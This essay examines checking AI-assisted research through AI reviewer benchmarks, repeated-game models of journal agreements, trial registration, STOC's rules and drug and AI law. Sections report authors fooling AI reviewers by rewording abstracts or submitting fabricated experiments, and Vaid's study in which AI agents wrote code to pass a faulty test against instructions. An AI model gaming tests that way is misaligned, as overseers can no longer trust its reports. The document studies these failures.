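Faster production can destroy the good state even if reviewing has not deteriorated. An author who can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time of one exploratory paper earns 0.70 instead of 0.45 when every reviewer is careful. In the main example, a faster checking tool that more than halved the time a reviewer saves by skimming would eliminate the bad state, because careful review would be the better choice at any workload in the model. A chatbot that writes a plausible review in seconds has the opposite effect, because it increases the time saved by skimming.

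You and colleagues think that even a few random audits of accepted papers would discourage authors from relying on appearance. In Liu and colleagues' example game, careful assessments must decide more than 75% of submissions to be certain of ending an established bad state. The results differ largely because an audit in the game only decides whether a paper is accepted, whereas exposure after publication could harm an author much more than losing one acceptance. Temporary support for careful reviewers can also work, but it has to last until the new habits sustain themselves. All the parameters are illustrative, so the thresholds are not recommendations for an actual conference.

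### How many errors AI checkers find

The case for speeding up review with AI depends on *m*, the share of errors that a check misses. Researchers usually estimate it by planting errors in real papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and tested 12 systems. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting information that a careful reviewer would ask for. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) gave four models 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, with and without a planted flaw.

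In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google tested the tool on 29 real errors in equations and proofs that had led authors to correct or retract 26 papers.

| Test | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Jayaram and colleagues | 55% with one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% with the full tool | Not measured in this test |
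| Zubeldia and colleagues | 1% to 81%, depending on the system and field | 1% to 23% of comments, leaving out the two weakest systems |
| Litvak | 30% to 71%, or 93% for all systems together | Not measured |
| Hamroun | 17% to 61%, depending on the model | 76% of reviews of the published articles asked for major revision or rejection |

These results have surpassed the 21% figure in *The Verification Bottleneck*. That figure matches the best result when SPOT, the benchmark that supplied the 29 errors, came out in 2025. Jayaram and colleagues graded more leniently, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but better models probably explain much of the rise. Most of these tests used models that are no longer the best available.

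How people use a model matters almost as much as which one they use. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, just to write a referee report, it found 29% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it found 61%. It could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did. The team's own system, Skepthical, has to open them. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%.

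OpenReviewer, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found less than 2% of the planted errors in both fields, which supports You and colleagues' warning about imitation. Its size may explain some of this, but learning to write like a reviewer evidently did not teach it to check papers for errors.

Running a model many times is a poor way to find more errors. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model makes ten comments per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error each time, so after ten runs somebody must read about 100 comments to find one that matters. Their tool instead divides a paper into parts, gives difficult parts more computing time, and merges the reports. Even so, only 56% of the authors who answered a survey at STOC thought its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Among the systems Zubeldia and colleagues tested, comments about mathematics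 were the least reliable. With the weakest systems excluded, 30% of those comments were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

An editor could therefore use such a tool to decide where a human reviewer should look, but not to accept or reject a paper. One of Hamroun's models recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the published articles, and another for 100%, so if these models made the decisions, the outcome would depend mainly on which one the journal had chosen. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones.

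### How authors can fool a checker

Benchmarks with planted errors don't test how AI reviewers handle people who are trying to get a paper accepted. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports a test in which rewording only the abstract, without changing the science, improved a paper's AI review. The strongest method succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the first AI review had recommended rejection. It took five minutes and cost $1. The reviewers were small, inexpensive models, which may be easier to fool than the best ones, but a journal with thousands of submissions might well choose a cheap model.

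Liu and colleagues describe a harsher test called BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never performed. Some AI review systems accepted as many as 82% of these papers. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a passing score. A journal's instructions to an AI reviewer can also affect the result. Torres reports an experiment in which one change to the prompt more than quadrupled the acceptance rate for the same set of published papers.

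In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, an auditor looking for hidden flaws in AI-generated research was right 54% of the time from the manuscript alone and 82% of the time when also given the code, logs and other records of the work. Inventing a consistent set of records also takes an author longer than polishing an abstract. A journal that wants a fast, reliable check should therefore ask for those records with the submission.

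### Errors that the producer and the checker share

A checker adds little if it resembles whoever produced the work. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors. Suppose authors run that system on their drafts and fix everything it finds. If the journal then runs the same system, it will catch few of the remaining 29, since repeating a model three times found no additional errors. If it runs all the other systems instead, it will catch 22.

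The last seven errors show the limits of adding more models, because all 11 systems missed them. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error getting past all of them would have been under 2%. All seven were omissions, such as a missing statement that the authors had reported every measure. A journal can catch these with an ordinary checklist.

AI checking can also look better than it is when different models miss the same errors. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, presents figures from an AI search for counterexamples in arXiv papers. The search found an error that undermined a central claim in 6% of 656 papers from before August 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting, so some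 of the improvement is probably real. But if they use models similar to the one in the search, they will have removed the errors it can find and left the ones it can't. The later figure also represents only two papers with such errors.

Benchmarks have the same weakness when AI plants the errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, warn that a language model may plant mistakes that other language models easily notice. Their best system caught 71.6% of such errors across eight fields, but it could catch fewer of the errors that experts care about.

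Knowing what a checker accepts can lead producers to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected code, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a single sentence, given only to the teams, which said that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

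Of the agents that had rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. Vaid's checks were tests rather than AI reviewers, so the experiments don't show that an AI reviewer would excuse a cheat. But a reviewer built on the same model as the agents and shown the same record might also come to treat passing as the goal. A laboratory can reduce this risk by using a checker from a different developer, hiding earlier decisions from it, and keeping some tests secret from the research agents.

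### Does AI make publishing slower and dearer?

Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argues in *AI in scientific publishing* (Science, 2026) that AI is making publishing slower, worse and more expensive. Submissions are rising and more of them contain errors made by AI, so they need more human checking. Software finds some of the errors, but staff have to interpret each report and raise the problems with the authors. Thorp thinks such errors may never disappear, because language models make probable connections instead of reasoning.

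The last point does not apply to a proof that passes Lean, which is equally sound however it was written. The argument about effort is stronger. GPT-5.5 cost only 30 cents per paper to run on Litvak's ten papers, but it made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. At that rate, if an editor needs two minutes to deal with each comment, a conference with 1,665 submissions, the number on STOC's public list, would spend about 2,800 hours on them.

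Zhao Bin of Fudan University replied to Thorp's editorial with a ten-point rebuttal on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026). Zhao's best objection is that Thorp gives no figures for false alarms, rejected papers or hours saved by editors. Zhao also blames the pressure to publish rather than AI, and accuses Thorp of treating early faults as permanent. Zhao suggests that savings in drug discovery outweigh the extra work at journals, but this overlooks the fact that drug companies keep those savings while journals pay for the checking.

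According to Phelan (2026) in *First Editorial of 2026*, Thorp described in January how *Science* had used a tool to check whether authors shared their data and code as its rules require. Thorp's blog post *Hating and loving AI in 2026* says that such tools improve papers but "are not saving money". As an editor who has to request the budget, Thorp is in a good position to know this, but one publisher's experience doesn't show whether the tools save money for others.

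*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) offers evidence that AI could replace some human work instead of adding to it. The study compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts, covering 124 papers. An AI judge from another company preferred the AI reviews on every criterion, as did former journal editors who judged a sample without knowing who had written them. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This is a strong result about the quality of reports, but the study did not measure whether the papers improved or what would happen if every journal switched to AI reviews.

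AI review is likely to narrow the range of research. Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, objects to making authors wait half a year for reports that their own AI could have written in seconds, but also fears that AI reviewers will favour safe work. A journal could respond by having software check for errors and asking human reviewers mainly to judge whether a paper is important.

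Companies are building AI tools to check manuscripts while the dispute continues. Google opened its Deep Review tool to the public on October 14, after trials on more than 15,000 manuscripts, according to Buntz's *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (2026). Google DeepMind and the publisher Springer Nature are developing another tool for peer review, according to Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026).

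Who runs the tool may matter more than which tool they use. If authors run it before submitting, each team spends under two hours on its own 51 comments, and the journal receives fewer flawed papers without reading any of the comments. Even a laboratory in a close race can spare two hours. If the journal runs the tool on top of its existing checks, Thorp is probably right about the burden. A journal could test this by running the tool on a random half of its submissions and comparing the two halves on staff hours, days to a decision and errors that readers later report.

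## Holding a standard by agreement among institutions

Even a check that AI has made faster takes some time and effort, and an institution that is the only one to require it may lose papers or money to those that don't. Several institutions can remove this disadvantage by agreeing on a coordinated norm, a standard they all apply although no law requires it. A promise by one company, such as OpenAI's to mathematicians, is weaker because it doesn't bind the company's rivals.

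Legislators can also hold a standard by law, and independent bodies can do so by certification. Four tests apply to all three methods:

- Whom does it bind?
- How fast can people set it and revise it?
- What does breaking it cost?
- How does it fail?

An agreement binds only the institutions that join it. A dozen editors can write one in a few months and change it at their next meeting. A member that breaks it rarely faces anything worse than embarrassment. Most agreements fail when members stop enforcing the rule but leave it in their instructions to authors.

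### When an agreement sustains itself

The theory of repeated games gives a condition under which even selfish members keep an agreement. Suppose several journals agree to require a check, and each decides in every round whether to apply it. A round might be an issue of a journal, a yearly conference or the release of a new AI model. A journal receives *R* per round while everyone applies the check, *T* if it alone stops, and *P* once the agreement collapses, where *T* > *R* > *P*. The others notice a breach after *k* rounds and then abandon the agreement for good. Each journal values the next round at *δ* times the present one, where *δ* is between 0 and 1.

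Keeping the agreement is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Breaking it brings *T* for *k* rounds and *P* ever after, which is worth [*T*(1 − *δ*^*k*) + *Pδ*^*k*]/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it is at least as good when

*δ*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right side is 0.5. For the agreement to hold, *δ* must be at least 0.5 if the others notice a breach after one round, and at least 0.79 if they need three rounds.

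Slow detection can do more damage when research speeds up. Suppose a breach takes six months to come out. If a round lasts two months, *k* is 3, and a laboratory with a *δ* of 0.85 keeps the agreement, because 0.85³ is 0.61. If AI shortens the round to half a month, *k* is 12. Since 0.85¹² is only 0.14, the same laboratory now breaks the agreement.

This calculation keeps *δ* the same when rounds get shorter, which isn't always right. If a laboratory discounts future income only because it prefers income this year to income next year, its *δ* would rise to about 0.96 for a half-month round, and its decision would not change. Shorter rounds weaken an agreement when each round uses up some of what the members are competing for. Priority for solving a famous problem can be won only once, so a laboratory that skips checks for 12 rounds may collect most of the available credit before anyone objects.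 In such a field, the detection of skipped checks has to speed up along with the research.

The condition also assumes that one breach ends the agreement forever. Members would seldom carry out that threat, because they would all lose the standard. But milder punishments deter less. If the others notice at once and drop the agreement for a single round, the breaker always comes out ahead with these numbers, because it gains 2 now and loses 2 later, which counts for less. Two rounds of punishment deter a breach only if *δ* is at least 0.62. It is usually better to punish only the breaker, for example by expelling it, and better still to design a norm that members gain little by breaking.

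### The medical journals' registration rule

Drug companies used to publish the trials in which a drug did well and leave many of the others unpublished. Researchers could also measure many outcomes and emphasize whichever looked best. If they measure ten unrelated outcomes of an inert drug, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the conventional 5% threshold for significance, and a 22% chance that at least one does so in the drug's favour. A reader who sees only the published paper can't detect either practice. Registration makes both detectable, because researchers must record the trial and its main outcome in a public database before they enrol the first patient.

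In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would no longer publish unregistered clinical trials. The editors of 11 journals signed the announcement, including those of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. Trials that started enrolling after July 1, 2005 had to register before the first patient joined, and older trials had until September 13. The registry had to be free, open to the public and run by a nonprofit body. The rule exempted early trials that study only how the body handles a drug or how toxic it is.

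The rule was effective in large part because of its timing. A company can't know at the start of a trial whether it will turn out well enough for a leading journal, and by the time it knows, it is too late to register properly. Any company that hoped for a prominent publication therefore had to register at the outset. Registration also took little time and did not delay the trial, so a journal that abandoned the rule would have attracted few extra papers. In the repeated game, this means *T* was only slightly above *R*.

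Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who worked on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%. Part of the rise came from older trials meeting the September deadline. But the editors' own review, *Clinical Trial Registration: Looking Back and Moving Ahead* (Laine and colleagues, 2007), reports that the registry held more than 40,000 trials by April 2007 and that researchers were adding over 200 a week. US law later required registration for many of the same trials, so the figures up to 2007 are the clearest evidence of what the journals achieved by themselves.

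The quality of the entries was worse. Zarin and colleagues found that companies left the main outcome field blank in 24% of the trials they registered during those five months. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials published in 2008 and found that only 46% had been registered with a clear main outcome before the trial ended. In 31% of these, the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. Mathieu and colleagues could tell which way the change worked in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result.

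Compliance was still poor a decade later. Al-Durra and colleagues (2020) examined 10,500 reports of randomised trials published in 2018, in more than 2,000 journals. About 71% gave a registration number, but of the 7,218 trials whose timing could be assessed, only 42% were registered before enrolling anyone. Many of those journals had never joined the agreement. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals, four of which had signed the 2004 statement. In 58 of the trials, the researchers had dropped or added outcomes without saying so. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

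The agreement therefore changed how researchers began trials much more than how editors handled the finished papers. Researchers who did not register a trial risked rejection, but a journal that ignored a late registration or a switched outcome risked very little. The editors' committee lists the many journals that say they follow its recommendations but does not check that they do.

Registration was probably still worth having. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Researchers began registering these trials in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Better standard care may explain some of the drop, because it leaves less room for a new treatment to improve outcomes, but a drop this large suggests that registration made it harder to present a failed trial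 as a success.

### What STOC's rules test

STOC, the theory conference that received 1,665 submissions for 2027, adopted new policies that apply only to authors who submit to it. Its program committee voted for the policies after what STOC describes as intense debates, and its steering committee approved them. The policies will become a coordinated norm only if other conferences adopt them too.

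The limit of five papers per author rations reviewers' time and mainly restrains people who already publish a lot. It doesn't test the papers themselves. The committee also worries about mediocre papers from authors who don't know the field's standards, but a thousand newcomers with one AI-written paper each would all stay within the limit.

Authors must put their names on their submissions, post them on arXiv and let STOC publish them. This raises the chance that somebody will expose an error, and the public list lets anyone see whether an author has exceeded the limit. Reviewers can also give a paper to an AI model without breaching confidentiality. Authors lose some flexibility, however. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, predicts in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that some authors will hold work back, because rivals can now build on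 a result that its authors are still extending.

The videos test whether at least one author understands the paper. An author must appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Preparing the talk is little extra work for someone who spent months on a proof, but a lot for someone who got one from a chatbot in an afternoon and has to learn it first. Fortnow thinks faking the whole video with AI would cost too much for now, though falling prices could soon change that.

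An author can understand a proof that is wrong or present a correct one poorly. STOC's instructions don't require reviewers to watch a video, but they allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This makes sense for choosing speakers at a meeting where people ask questions, but less sense as verification, because it can exclude a true theorem without anyone finding anything wrong with it. Watching 1,665 videos of 25 minutes each would also take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members even if only one member watched each video.

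### If a rival conference declines to follow

FOCS, the other leading general conference in the field, has not decided on its policies for 2027. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers whether the conference should limit submissions, require videos, archive submissions publicly and keep its reviewing anonymous. The survey is open until January 4, 2027, and its results are not binding.

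If FOCS declined to join, authors who couldn't explain their papers or who had a sixth paper would have a reason to submit there. Total reviewing would hardly fall, and FOCS would do more of it. A conference earns little from extra submissions, so being the only lax venue might leave it worse off than joining the others. If so, *T* would be below *R*, and each conference would want to keep the rules even if nobody could punish a breach. A journal that charges authors per accepted paper has the opposite incentive, because it earns more by accepting more papers.

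Losing strong authors is a bigger risk for STOC. If well-known researchers sent their best work to FOCS to avoid recording a talk or revealing unfinished ideas, STOC's prestige would fall and a later committee might drop the rules. Submissions doubled, which suggests that the rules haven't deterred many people, but that count predates the video deadline and doesn't show who stayed away.

Shared rules can also lead a stricter venue to loosen its own. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in its papers for 2026. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced that the conference would now allow such text if authors disclose it, to bring its policy closer to that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers many computing conferences. They didn't mention competition for papers. Lifting the ban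 doesn't relax a verification standard, because a ban on AI writing doesn't check evidence. But a conference with a demanding replication rule could face the same pressure to match an association's common policy, so an agreement should set a minimum and state that members may require more.

### Limiting how many papers a hiring committee considers

Conference rules don't remove the reward for having many papers. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that computer scientists often count papers too. To change this, Fortnow recommends a proposal from a group of theory faculty. A committee would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, which the candidate would choose. The committee would also test candidates' understanding of these works more thoroughly, for instance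 by having them explain a proof at a blackboard.

The limit weakens the incentive to produce papers in bulk but doesn't remove it, because a candidate with more papers has more to choose from. If each paper has a one-in-ten chance of being outstanding, a candidate who writes three has a 27% chance of producing at least one outstanding paper, while a candidate who writes 20 has an 88% chance. The limit therefore has to be combined with the test of understanding. Otherwise, candidates could submit the three most impressive papers that an AI system wrote for them. Lovén similarly argues that if institutions adopt only some of a set of reforms that depend on each other, people exploit the gap, and the outcome can be worse than with no reform.

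Nobody outside a hiring committee can see whether it counted a fourth paper. In the repeated game, *k* is then so large that *δ*^*k* is almost zero, and the agreement holds only among departments that gain nothing by breaking it. Many departments may be in that position, since they want good colleagues rather than long publication lists. But candidates apply to many departments and can't tell which ones count extra papers, so they will keep writing them until they believe that most departments have stopped counting them. A department could help by publishing the limit in its job advertisement and accepting only three recent papers in its application form, which would make the rule visible and hard to break.

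In Harvard CMSA's report, the mathematicians at Harvard's October summit argue that mathematics must stop placing primary value on the first demonstration of a result, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. They ask departments to also reward clear exposition, formalization, and independent proofs that overlap with AI-generated work. Researchers would then lose less by coming second and be less tempted to skip checks. But the proposal gives committees no number to follow, so it will be even harder to tell whether a department has adopted it than whether the department considers only three papers.

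### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It concerns the safety of AI models rather than research findings, but safety claims also need checking, and some of the companies that signed are competing to announce discoveries first.

The declaration's signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to be able to shut down their models, and to disclose known risks. The declaration sets no dates and no common limit on risk. On incidents, it provides only for "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

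The Paris declaration's coverage is also incomplete. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including Japan and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. A signatory that delayed a model for testing could therefore still lose customers to Google.

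Agreements like this often start vague because the parties would not sign anything firmer. A shared format for results could make a later rule easier to enforce, but for now members can't punish a breach because the text doesn't define one. A company that refuses outside testing can say that the testing wasn't appropriate. By contrast, anyone could check whether a company had kept a promise to publish an outside evaluation within 30 days of releasing a model.

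| Agreement | Whom it binds | How fast people set it | What breaking it costs | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Journals that adopt it and, through them, researchers who want to publish there | About ten months from announcement to first deadline | Researchers risk rejection; journals risk little | Editors accept late registrations and changed outcomes |
| STOC's rules | Authors who submit to STOC | One conference cycle | Withdrawal or rejection | Authors go elsewhere, or reviewers ignore the videos |
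| Hiring proposal | Departments that choose to follow it | One hiring season | Nothing, unless the department has made the rule public | Committees go on counting papers |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies that signed | One meeting, with no dates for carrying it out | No stated penalty | Each company decides what is appropriate |

Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, recommends building such agreements in three stages, modeled on trial registration. One venue tries a rule, a coalition of journals or conferences adopts it, and then funders make it a condition of their grants. STOC has reached the first stage. The Paris Call began with a coalition before anyone had shown that a particular rule worked, which may be one reason its text is so general.

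### Whether incumbents use norms to keep others out

Famous journals, established researchers and large companies write most of these norms, so newcomers may suspect them of protecting themselves from competition. Professions have done this before. The US National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1978.

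The suspicion is fair when a norm is harder for a newcomer with sound work to meet than for an incumbent. Trial registration is not such a norm, because it is free and a small hospital can do it as easily as a multinational drug company. It probably burdened the large companies more, since they had more unfavourable trials to hide. The 11 journals that agreed on it included small ones from Croatia, Denmark and New Zealand.

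STOC's limit on submissions mostly affects established researchers, but Fortnow warns in a post on Computational Complexity that it could hurt students whose adviser is very active. If an adviser has written one paper with each of eight students, three of those papers can't go to STOC. Fortnow also warns that the videos may put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage. Authors can ask the committee's chair for an exception to any of the rules, but this helps only those who know they can ask.

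Naming the authors gives newcomers their best reason to complain. STOC had hidden authors' names from reviewers since 2023. At a computer science conference in 2017, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. When reviewers could see the names, the odds that they would recommend a famous author's paper were 1.63 times as high, enough to raise an even chance to 62%. STOC could have its reviewers judge papers without seeing the names first and watch the videos later, but public posting lets any reviewer look up the authors.

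The hiring proposal also favours incumbents because it considers any number of works from before July 2026 but only three later ones. A candidate who had finished ten papers by then could show thirteen, while someone who started research that summer could show only three. Committees could fix this by limiting earlier works as well.

Expensive checks are a harder problem because even a rule that treats everyone alike can exclude those with less money. Lovén expects the cost of reproducing results and recording their origins to fall most heavily on poorer institutions, countries in the Global South and fields without good software for the job. Lovén proposes a shared checking service with fee waivers, and seats for poorer institutions on the body that writes the rules. Without these, a large laboratory could support a costly requirement in good faith and still gain from it as smaller rivals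 dropped out. STOC calls its rules experiments, and its committee could test for this harm by comparing acceptance rates for first-time authors before and after 2027.

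## Holding a standard by law

Authors can avoid STOC's rules by submitting elsewhere, and companies can avoid the Paris Call by not signing it, but neither can opt out of the law in a country where they work or do business. Legislators can therefore require a check of every competitor, so that none gains by dropping it. But most laws apply to things that people sell, fund or are harmed by, and many scientific findings don't fall into any of these categories.

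### Which findings the law can reach

Legislators can set the minimum evidence that a seller must be able to show. They can ban the sale of a product until an official agrees that it meets that minimum. They can also attach conditions to public research money and make people pay for the harm they cause.

A minimum standard of evidence does little unless a regulator also controls what may be sold. US law requires companies to have evidence for the claims they make about dietary supplements, but since 1994 it has let them sell most supplements without first proving anything to the FDA. The agency didn't ban supplements containing ephedra, a stimulant, until 2004, after years of reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. A drug company, by contrast, needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug. In the rule for deciding whether to release a result unchecked, this control makes *V*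 close to zero, because being first is worth little to a company that can't yet sell its product.

A legal approval requirement can hold a standard only for findings that end up in a product that needs approval. A mathematical proof, for example, doesn't need anyone's permission. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for any disease, so a paper about a new use for an old drug can change treatment without FDA review. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21% of US prescriptions for 160 common drugs were for unapproved uses, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. AI systems that search for new uses of old drugs could produce many more such papers.

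Few laws cover findings that a company uses internally. One US law requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they learn that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over claims that it had withheld what it knew about a chemical used to make Teflon. But the requirement covers only evidence of danger, so a company has nothing to report if it relies on an AI system's mistaken finding that a chemical is harmless.

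Conditions on funding can cover research that never leads to a product. When the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked the scientists it funded in 2005 to put their papers in a free public archive, fewer than 5% did so. Congress made this compulsory in 2008, and compliance eventually reached about 75%. However, the federal government pays for less than a fifth of American research and development, and the AI laboratories racing to announce proofs and enzymes mostly pay for their own work.

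Liability covers products that never needed permission, but only after somebody is hurt and can show that the product caused the injury. DePuy, whose ASR hip implant had reached patients without a clinical trial, agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to some 8,000 Americans. Most of them couldn't have sued if the ASR had gone through the FDA's full approval process, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full approval blocks most such claims. This gives device companies some reason to choose full approval over an easier route. A start-up has less to fear from lawsuits because it can't pay more than it owns.

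People harmed by errors in a publication usually get no compensation. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, because the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, covers software and AI systems but doesn't treat information as a product.

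### The "substantial evidence" test for drugs

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress set the minimum standard of evidence that new US drugs must still meet. Companies must provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug works, which the statute defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Arnold & Porter list the features of such investigations under FDA regulations, including a clear protocol, a suitable control group, and methods of choosing and assigning patients that limit bias.

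The FDA long read the plural "investigations" as requiring at least two trials. The 1997 amendment lets it accept a single trial, but only if it determines, based on relevant science, that the trial and confirmatory evidence are enough.

Congress hasn't changed that wording since, but the FDA now applies it differently under the one-trial default. *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, put the cost of a second trial at $50 million to $500 million and said it adds two to four years. It also pointed out that the FDA could reverse the announced default at any time without a formal process.

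Under the June draft guidance, the FDA may accept a trial result that misses the usual 2.5% threshold if other evidence for the drug is strong. Suppose 10% of candidate drugs work. Raising the allowed chance of passing an inert drug from 2.5% to 5% would then increase the share of wrong approvals after one trial from 20% to 33%, unless the other evidence compensated for the looser threshold.

Courts seldom stop the FDA from accepting too little evidence. A company can sue when the agency rejects its drug, but people who think an approval was too lax usually can't show that it harmed them personally, which US courts require. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the FDA's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone on these grounds.

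The FDA can also approve a drug against its own advisers' judgement. In 2020 none of the 11 outside experts who voted on the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm accepted its one successful trial as the main evidence that it worked. The FDA approved it in 2021 based on its effect on plaques in the brain. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for it outside clinical trials, and the manufacturer abandoned it in 2024.

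### The EU AI Act's research exclusions

The EU AI Act regulates AI across most of the economy but largely exempts research. It doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, or to their output. It also exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both exclusions remain after the July 2026 amendments, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

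Using a system only in-house doesn't exempt a company from the Act, because a developer's own use counts as putting the system into service. The Act therefore covers an in-house program that screens job applicants, but it excludes systems built only for research, such as one that predicts how proteins bind. Claude doesn't qualify for this exclusion, even when a biologist uses it for research, because Anthropic sells it for many purposes.

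The Act doesn't require anyone to check the biologist's claim about the protein, because its duties concern the AI system, including its documentation, testing and risks. Removing the exclusions would put more AI systems under supervision, but it still wouldn't require anyone to verify their discoveries.

The amendment also shows that legislators can weaken a law before anyone has had to obey it. It took effect on July 27, six days before the rules for many high-risk AI systems were due to apply, and postponed them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the most consequential change.

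The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late, which made compliance harder than expected. It also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether a system counts as high-risk. Whether a system has a safety function now depends on the purpose its provider intends, so the provider gains some influence over the system's risk tier.

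### The "Gold Standard Science" order

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It lists nine qualities that science should have, including being reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. The order applies to federal agencies and their staff when they produce or use science. The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies including the NIH published their plans in August. A separate order that month asked for research grants to include a commitment to gold standard science, which extends the policy to universities.

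Few scientists object to the nine qualities themselves, and agencies do sometimes rely on weak studies. But the order doesn't specify which check a finding must pass, so two officials could apply it to the same study and disagree. The day before Trump signed the order, a government commission published a report on children's health that cited several studies that didn't exist. The order doesn't specifically require anyone to look up a report's references.

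Critics worry more about who enforces the order. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee to handle alleged violations and correct the agency's science. The order also told agencies to undo the Biden administration's changes to scientific integrity policies, some of which protected scientists from political interference. Thousands of scientists signed a letter warning that officials could use the order to reject findings they disliked.

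A demanding standard can also exclude good evidence. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data others couldn't check, which would have counted against health research based on confidential patient records. A court struck the rule down within a month. Nobody can sue to enforce the 2025 order, and any later president can revoke it.

### How a large market exports its standard

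Competition between countries can raise standards as well as lower them. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes how California's strict limits on car exhaust spread. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, so they learned to build cleaner cars. German companies that already met American limits then supported stricter limits in Europe, where the new rules would burden their rivals more.

Anu Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), sets out when a single jurisdiction can do this. It needs a large market, the ability to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and making separate versions for different markets must cost companies more than meeting the strictest standard everywhere.

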